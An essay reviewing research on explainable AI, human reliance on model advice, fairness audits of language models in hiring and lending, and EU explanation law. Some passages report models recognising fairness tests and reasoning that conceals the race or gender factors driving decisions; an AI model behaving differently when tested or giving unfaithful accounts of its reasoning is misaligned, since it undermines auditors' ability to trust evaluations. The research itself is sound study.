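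For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining systems that process text. Seven of them used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's inner workings.

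Thirteen of the 15 interviewees gave motives that Dhaini and colleagues classify wholly or partly as "explain to justify". This category is much broader than epistemic or moral justification, because it includes winning users' trust and complying with the law. One interviewee wanted explanations to "reassure the clients", which an explanation might do even if the model was poor. Four wanted to debug their models. Discrimination does not appear in the summary of anyone's motives. All 15 had used methods from the same family as LIME and SHAP, but 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

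*Position* surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and let them name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty-six said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a study with users. Eight had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

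Published research has a similar gap. The same paper used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with people, and 11% formally defined their goal. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 22 of 25 checks, so these percentages are approximate.

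Stated goals and actual uses therefore differ, most clearly where organisations promise transparency to the public but use the methods to debug models. Krishnan is right that the word covers several other aims. But the builders in these studies mentioned trust and debugging more than non-discrimination, and examining how a model works is often a reasonable way to debug it. The samples are small, and Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews. None of these studies asked people whose applications had been refused, and they may well want something else.

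Trust is a questionable goal, because a bank's staff should trust a model only as far as it is reliable. Experimenters have therefore tested whether explanations help people tell when a model is wrong.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Some early experiments tested whether people could work out what a model would do. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants models that researchers usually consider readable. Participants were asked to compute the output for a given input, which directly tests simulatability, and to say how a small change to the input would affect the output. They made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic operations rose. This fits Lipton's argument that a large linear model may be harder to simulate than a tiny neural network.

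Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a linear model that used either two or eight features, and saw either its formula or only its output. The two models gave nearly identical predictions for the test apartments, so any difference between the groups that had a model had to come from how it was presented.

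Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued this apartment. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The experimenters repeated the experiment with another 750 participants, dividing prices by ten to match typical American homes, and got similar results.

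The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before it introduced the model. The researchers could then calculate how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the two-feature formula as to the eight-feature black box. However, those who saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves.

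Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a notice that an apartment was unusual. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

These results bear on the dispute between Buijsman and Krishnan about whether understanding a model helps people catch its mistakes on outliers. Knowing the formula did not help participants, while a simple warning of the kind Krishnan could recommend removed the harm. But the formula gave them no reason to think about the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. An explanation that drew attention to how the model treated the strange feature, as in Buijsman's example of the seasonal fisherman, might do better.

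### Following a model only when it is right

A person relies on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. By 2023, many experiments had tested whether explanations help people do this. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that these experiments had generally failed to confirm that they do. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes some studies in which people made better decisions with explanations, but adds that the explanations may have led them to trust the AI blindly. Agreeing with a model more often improves people's decisions if the model is right more often than they are.

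Researchers can count cases of correct and incorrect advice separately to tell whether the advice improves people's judgement or only persuades them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment with 240 people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75% of the listings. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

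Some participants also saw a short written explanation. Independently of this, some saw two separate verdicts in addition to the overall one, one based on the photographs and the other on the technical details.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
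| Overall verdict with an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All verdicts, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points on average, because people who saw them followed the AI's correct advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Every group made fewer correct decisions than it would have by always following the AI, which was right in 75% of cases.

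The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. When its advice was right 75% of the time, the group that saw everything was correct about five percentage points more often than the group that saw only the overall verdict. If people had behaved the same way with advice that was right half the time, the groups would have scored 56.4% and 55.8% respectively. With even less accurate advice, the explanations and extra verdicts would have made people's decisions worse.

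The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. People then followed the AI more, even though the experimenters had chosen the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Krishnan's proposal for combining sources carries the same danger, because users may take agreement as proof without checking whether the sources share mistakes.

GPT-5.1 wrote the explanations along with its verdicts, and nobody checked whether the explanations described how it had reached those verdicts. The experiment is therefore a better test of the plausible text that chatbots now provide than of faithful explanations. The apartment experiments do not have this weakness, because the formula that participants saw was the model itself. Seeing the formula did not help them catch mistakes either.

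Mishra and colleagues also cite two statistical summaries of earlier experiments. In one, AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Some kinds of help have worked better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified rows of data or short biographies. Highlighting the important features did not improve their overall performance, but showing them similar past cases did. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) discusses a study in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones.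 It also cites evidence that explanations reduce blind acceptance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile.

People can compare the advice with past cases and sources, while a list of important features mostly describes the advice. A loan officer might learn more from the repayment records of five similar borrowers than from a chart showing that income counted for 40% of the score. The records would be evidence about the applicant, and the officer could use them without understanding the model.

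Expertise also sometimes makes a difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions with tutors and people recruited online. When participants saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for the online recruits. When participants saw only the AI's written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

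### Fairer decisions and impressions of fairness

People might use an explanation to notice that a model discriminates and to correct its decisions. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 participants. Each read 14 short biographies, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small payment for every correct answer. All participants received the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

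One group saw no explanation. Another saw LIME highlight words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the last group saw it highlight words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Both explanations were accurate, but they described different models. The researchers had trained the two models on separate vocabularies, but both made the same recommendations for these biographies.

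Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. The group without explanations was right 59.5% of the time, the group that saw job-related words 56.9%, and the group that saw gendered words 58.0%, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the explanations affected how fair people thought the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average fairness rating was 3.53 with job-related words and 2.54 with gendered words.

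The explanations also changed which mistakes people made. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap was smaller, at 9.7 points, among participants who saw gendered words, and larger among those who saw job-related words.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Such overrides can reduce a gap without improving accuracy. Of the six women whom the AI labelled teachers in the study, three were teachers and three were professors. Changing two of these six labels at random would, on average, correct one mistake and introduce another, so fewer female professors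 but more female teachers would be mislabelled.

So the explanations did affect the fairness of decisions, at least on a measure that compares errors between men and women. They helped only when the highlighted words looked suspicious. The model whose highlighted words were job-related made the same stereotyped mistakes, and its explanations made people more willing to accept them. Explanations could likewise make people more willing to accept the decisions of a bank's model that disadvantaged an ethnic group through an ordinary-looking feature.

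A person may reasonably object to a model that uses the word "wife" to identify a teacher, even if another model makes the same recommendations without it. But participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings were no better at identifying its wrong recommendations than those who gave it the highest, although they overrode 52% of its recommendations and the other group overrode 31%.

Other studies of perceived fairness give more reason for caution. According to Deck and colleagues, people's fairness ratings in one experiment depended mainly on whether the decision favoured them. In another, explanations made people see a system as fairer even when the scenario presented it as unfair. A third study found that companies have an incentive to choose whichever explanation is least likely to expose unfair treatment.

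Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a display of an AI's bias. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. The researchers built the cases from American court records and gave the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so that any difference in treatment came from the decision-makers. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a picture of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group.

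Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the picture than when they decided alone. This result is more encouraging than that of Schoeffer and colleagues, but it is unclear whether the explanation caused it. The AI's recommendations were balanced in all cases, and adding the picture improved fairness only marginally. The bias figures were randomly generated, so participants could not have learned anything about a real model from them. Seeing them may have prompted participants to be fair, which would also explain why sex bias fell when the picture was about ethnicity.

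Even with real figures, such a display would show the result of an outcome audit but not how the model reached its recommendations. Krishnan would count it as an alternative to interpretability, although Daish and colleagues call it an explanation.

### Choosing what to measure

Because these experiments assigned people to groups or conditions at random, or varied the order of the conditions, they can show that a particular presentation changed what people did. The results are harder to generalise, because most participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on cases that affected no one. A loan officer who uses the same model for years may learn where it fails, and an officer who has to answer for bad loans has more reason to check it. The experimenters also decided how often and in what way the AI would be wrong. Such experiments can also miss small effects. Mishra and colleagues calculate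 that theirs could reliably detect an average difference of 3.7 percentage points, but not much less.

Researchers would like a cheaper substitute for human participants, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes an attempt to use AI models. On the biographies, the models were so accurate on their own that advice could help them only slightly, which made them poor stand-ins for people who need help.

No measurement of users' behaviour, even in a better experiment, can settle what "interpretable" means. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour should define the word, rather than the intuitions of the people who build models. This would at least stop developers from calling a model interpretable just because it has few features. But in their own experiments, showing people a short formula made them better at predicting the model's output and worse at correcting one of its mistakes.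 Whether the formula made the model more interpretable depends on which of these abilities the word refers to.

If a bank wants loan officers to catch errors, these results are a reason to try warnings about unusual applications before formulas. An applicant who wants to know when to reapply has to predict the model's decision, and the short formula is better for that. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helped people challenge a decision about their own lives, which is the most important use under the normative standard.

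## Tests for discrimination run on models

In experiments, people's impressions of a model's fairness were a poor guide to whether it discriminated. Krishnan would instead examine the model's outcomes and training data, though Buijsman thinks such checks may miss some problems. Auditors have tested many real systems, especially language models that screen job applications, and their results are relevant to both views.

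### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A lender that adds ten points to every woman's risk score discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when it disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason. The bank's two-year rule may be an example if women leave work to look after children more often than men do. That would depend largely on how well time in a job predicts repayment and whether a less harmful rule would predict it equally well.

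An obvious precaution is to withhold the protected characteristic from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any model that lacks this input meets the standard, even if other inputs carry the same information. Features that correlate with a protected characteristic are called proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example that a name on a résumé can reveal a person's sex by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of visits. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing set of features a complex proxy.

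A feature's correlation with a protected characteristic does not establish that a model discriminates. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the model may not use the feature, and even if it does, the protected group may not be worse off. A credit model might give postcodes no weight, for example, because income predicts default better. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines part of a model as a proxy only if it both correlates with the protected characteristic and influences the output.

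### An outcome audit with numbers

Suppose a bank approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 210 of 1,000 from group B. The approval rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank would have needed 240 approvals in group B, 30 more than it gave, to reach a ratio of 0.80. The rule was never meant for lending, and it may not last in employment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines.

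The difference in the bank's approval rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 percentage points. If the bank had approved 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 21 of 100 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the interval would run from about −3 to 21 points, which includes zero.

The ratio leaves open why the rates differ. Here are two sets of decisions that both produce it:

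| Cause of the gap | Group A, low debts | Group A, high debts | Group B, low debts | Group B, high debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups have different debts | 240 of 600 approved | 60 of 400 approved | 96 of 240 approved | 114 of 760 approved |
| The bank treats the groups differently | 240 of 600 approved | 60 of 400 approved | 168 of 600 approved | 42 of 400 approved |

In the first row, the bank approves 40% of people with low debts and 15% of people with high debts in both groups. In the second row, the two groups have the same debts, but in group B the bank approves only 28% of people with low debts and 10.5% of people with high debts. An auditor who has the debt figures can tell the two situations apart. Real applicants differ in many other ways, though, and a difference missing from the auditor's data could also produce the second row.

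The same decisions can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that 90% of the approved borrowers in each group repay, and that 600 applicants in group A and 420 in group B would repay if they got a loan. The bank then approves 270 of the 600 and 189 of the 420, which is 45% of the good borrowers in both groups. By this measure it treats the groups equally, but it also approves 30 of the 400 people in group A who would default (7.5%) and only 21 of the 580 in group B (3.6%). Caraker and colleagues compare their own theorem to earlier proofs that several attractive measures, including equal false positive rates and calibration (a given score meaning the same risk in every group), cannot all hold when the groups differ in how often they default. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and some require estimating how many refused applicants would have repaid.

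A matched test avoids the problem of different finances. The auditor submits the same application twice and changes only the name, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the name. The test would show no difference in the first row of the table, but would show one in the second row if the model were reacting to names. It would not detect harm from the two-year rule, because both copies of the application give the same time in the job. A conventional credit model that never receives the name would pass automatically. The test is more informative for language models, which usually process the whole application.

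### Matched tests of language models

Economists first used matched applications to test human employers. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with distinctively Black names. A later experiment at 108 large American firms found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings and said yes or no to a phone interview. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex.

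GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave acceptably may have reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and they had only one model from 2023.

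A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Even the later model with the fewest reversals gave the two candidates different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these reversals may not be due to race, since swapping one White name for another might also change the answer in a borderline case, but each would matter to the applicant.

Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applications, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check that their method could detect bias,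 they planted some in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect the smallest differences. Their results are less conclusive for rankings of loan applicants than of job applicants.

One study found that the form of a test can matter as much as the names. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are no evidence that the models were hiding a preference. When the applications varied in quality, the models volunteered that they were being tested only 2% of the time. The first candidate on the list had an advantage at least comparable to the largest demographic effect in the rankings.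 One of the researchers' checks at first appeared to show that Black names lowered ratings by 0.32 points. This difference arose because the groups had different applications, and it shrank to 0.01 when they had the same ones.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, changing more than just the name. They asked five models to estimate a suitable salary, each in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

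The male versions had titles and pronouns such as "Mr." and "he/him", and descriptions such as "decisive". The female versions had "Mrs." or "Ms.", "she/her", and descriptions such as "empathetic". In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Paying "Mr." more than "Ms." for the same work is direct discrimination. Paying more for "decisive" than for "empathetic" applies the same rule to everybody, but it is closer to indirect discrimination if people tend to describe men as decisive and women as empathetic.

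Some audits find an advantage for men or White candidates, some find the opposite, and some find no difference. They used different models, signs of identity and questions. An employer can't assume that a model that passed someone else's test will treat its own applicants equally.

### Reducing bias from inside a model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also began with outcome tests. In simple hiring scenarios, telling models not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, for instance by naming the company, describing its culture, or asking for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points.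 The simple tests had missed this bias, as Buijsman might have predicted, but more realistic outcome tests were enough to find it.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning that several models wrote before their decisions, and also had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its reasoning mentioned either as a factor.

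To reduce the bias, they edited the internal values of four open models. They first ran a set of artificial examples through each model and averaged its internal values for each group. The difference between, say, the White and Black averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u, and the point halfway between the averages gives a neutral position b. As the model processes a résumé, software replaces its internal values v with:

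v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If the group averages lie at 4 and 2, then b is 3, and résumés at 4.5 and 1.5 both move to 3. The edit doesn't change the part of v perpendicular to u. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender, and applied both corrections at every layer and every position in the text.

The gaps fell to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. The edit worked even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, a kind of example the researchers had not used to build it. It also lowered scores on a general test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description.

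The researchers needed examples labelled by group, some averages and a subtraction. Nobody had to understand an explanation, but they did rely on an earlier finding of interpretability research, that language models often represent a concept as a direction among their internal values. The method counts as mechanistic interpretability only in a broad sense, because it does not trace the steps from a résumé to a decision. The study supports Krishnan's argument fairly well. The researchers named their goal, measured it without looking inside the model, and used the same measurements to confirm that the edit had worked. But the most reliable remedy they found was to edit the model's internals, which required access to them, rather than to change the training data or instruct the model.

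Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internal representations of models that had passed an outcome test. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, decided 1,500 mortgage applications, each in two versions, one with a White-associated name and one with a Black-associated name. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. But the average difference between its internal representations of the two versions grew from layer to layer until the last, where it nearly disappeared. When the researchers added a large multiple of this difference to the middle layers, the model refused almost all of the 32 applications with White-associated names in their sample that it had previously approved. Shifting the representations of refused applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction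 had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less influence, so the effect was not simply due to changing a name.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that outcome tests are not enough, but their experiment supports a more limited claim. They multiplied the average difference by as much as 40, so the reversals show what the model could do with racial information, not what it does with an ordinary application. The information is still a reason for concern, because Karvonen and Marks found that a more realistic prompt can bring out bias in a model that seemed to have none. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to look for a readable feature corresponding to race, and found none. Here too, researchers could change the model's decisions without having a readable explanation.

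A change in outputs also does not prove that a model has lost the information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a common editing method made Llama-2 prefer words of the opposite gender in 92.6% of cases. A new classifier still recovered the original gender from the edited internal values 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit. Karvonen and Marks used a different kind of edit, so these figures do not apply directly to theirs.

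### Feature attributions as a detector of bias

Approval rates do not identify the feature behind a disparity, but a feature attribution might. *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, presented two fictional cases based on SHAP at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. In one, an employer tells a rejected applicant that the three most important factors were that she had limited experience, attended an all-female college, and did not know a programming language. She can see immediately that the college reveals her sex, and she may have grounds for a complaint.

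A bank might explain a refusal by listing a ten-year-old account, four credit cards and the absence of a real estate loan. Men and women differ in property ownership for historical reasons, so the missing loan may be a proxy for sex. A reader who didn't know this would see nothing suspicious in the list. An audit of outcomes could show that the bank refuses more women, even if no one had suspected that property loans mattered.

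The cases are fictional, so they are not evidence of how often SHAP exposes bias in practice. Fahimi and colleagues also mention real systems with visible faults. Amazon withdrew a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A model designed for Austria's public employment service gave a negative weight to being female, and anyone with the formula could have seen that weight.

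Attributions are least useful when the protected characteristic has no weight of its own. In the first row of the table above, the bank's decisions depend only on debts, so an accurate attribution would give ethnic origin zero, even though the approval ratio is 0.70. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar result for a neural network trained on Adult, a standard set of US census records. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564. The paper infers that race affected the predictions through correlated features. That is plausible, but the two numbers do not identify those features or show whether using them was justified.

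*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that even when a model is given the protected characteristic, SHAP may divide the credit between race and a postcode, which can mislead people about where the discrimination comes from. Caraker and colleagues proved that retraining a model can reverse the ranking of two closely correlated features up to half of the time. An auditor who cleared a model because income ranked above postcode might therefore have to condemn its replacement, even though it was trained on the same data. Developers can also produce explanations that hide a model's discrimination.

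Attributions are more useful for raising suspicions. Once a postcode appears on the list, the bank can rerun the application with a different postcode and see whether the answer changes, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* recommends for simple proxies. Complex proxies are harder to test this way. No single pixel in a photograph represents skin colour, so a tester would need images of people who differ only in skin colour. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents an alternative for people who have the model itself. Software analyses the model's program, finds the part that acts as a proxy, and can then alter it.

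### What can be found from outside, and what needs judgement

Auditors can detect unequal results without looking inside a model, whatever the cause. They can also detect direct discrimination if they can vary the protected characteristic, or signs of it, in the model's inputs. In principle, they could discover any difference in a model's decisions by running it on the right inputs. Evidence from inside the model becomes important when nobody knows which inputs those are, or when nobody can construct them.

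A model might unfairly refuse members of group B who live in one district and be just as unreasonably generous to those in another. The group's overall approval rate could then equal group A's, and a test that changed only names would not detect the problem. An analyst who saw how the model used districts would know to compare them. Evidence from inside the model also helps an engineer who has found a disparity decide which part of it to change. And it might help to establish whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Vohra and Ravikiran could not determine from its answers.

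Neither kind of evidence settles which disparities are wrong. Replacing "debts" with "postcodes" in the table would change none of the numbers, but many people who accept refusals based on debt would object to refusals based on an address. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* describes software that finds each use of a proxy but relies on a separate ethical judgement about whether that use is appropriate.

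To guide the judgement, Fahimi and colleagues distinguish bias that a system introduces from inequality that it reproduces accurately. They would correct the first in the system and address the second through social change. They admit the line is hard to draw. A hiring model trained mostly on men's CVs may misrepresent qualified women, or it may accurately reflect an unequal industry. Gao and colleagues regard a preference for Black candidates as no more acceptable than a preference for White ones. Someone who saw a preference for Black candidates as compensation for discrimination elsewhere would disagree, and counting more callbacks would not resolve the disagreement.

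## What laws and courts require of an explanation

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide what a refused applicant can demand from a lender. Their laws and rulings are evidence of what institutions want when they ask for an explanation. Institutions may want a description of how the decision was made, a justification for it, grounds on which the applicant can challenge it, or protection from discrimination. A single provision can combine several of these.

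### The General Data Protection Regulation

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most for automated refusals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

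The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which does not create rights by itself. Górski reports that lawyers therefore disagreed over whether people had a right to an explanation or only to general information. An appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights a system used across all cases. A loan applicant might then learn that income had half the weight in a bank's model, but not that their credit history had decided their own case.

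Lenders often buy credit scores from outside agencies, which raised the question of whether the lender or the agency makes the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main authority on Article 15. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score. But the score indicated very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

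The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and the agency went to court, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 the court ruled in CK's favour. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision too, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said the agency would have to disclose the data it had processed (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert added that CK should see a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

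With that information CK could have recalculated her own score, so the expert was in effect asking for simulatability. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Taylor had counted complexity among the obstacles to a right to explanation. It may remain a practical difficulty, but companies cannot use the complexity of a calculation as a legal defence.

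The court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how it used them. The £45,000 statement might therefore not be enough on its own, because it reveals that the bank used income but not whether it also used the applicant's age or address. A bank could probably comply by listing the data it used and saying how much a change in each item would have affected the result.

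A company also cannot refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The court requires a description of the process mainly so that people can state their point of view and contest the decision. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the court did not require a justification. The agency did not have to show that its score predicts who will pay a phone bill, or that someone's address is an acceptable reason to refuse them.

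Protection from discrimination comes mostly from other rules. Article 22 restricts automated decisions based on certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin but not sex. An explanation can still help. If CK learned that her sex had lowered her score, she could complain under equality law, even though she could not audit the agency's scores for other people.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends to decisions that people make with the help of an AI system, and covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right even if the employer's staff made the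 final choice from a list ranked by software.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires a description of the decision-making process. It is unclear whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons that would justify it. The article does not mention contesting the decision, but Górski points out that the Act's preamble links explainability to people's right to defend themselves.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. Shortly before that date, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Systems already in use when those rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although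 those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore avoid the obligation for years by keeping an old model.

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses. But Article 86 may add little for loan applicants, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski argues that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already does. The directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment whenever it involved automated processing of their data, even if a bank employee signs off on the decision. It also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. This limit comes closer to a standard of justification than the right to an explanation does, because it restricts which reasons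 a lender may use.

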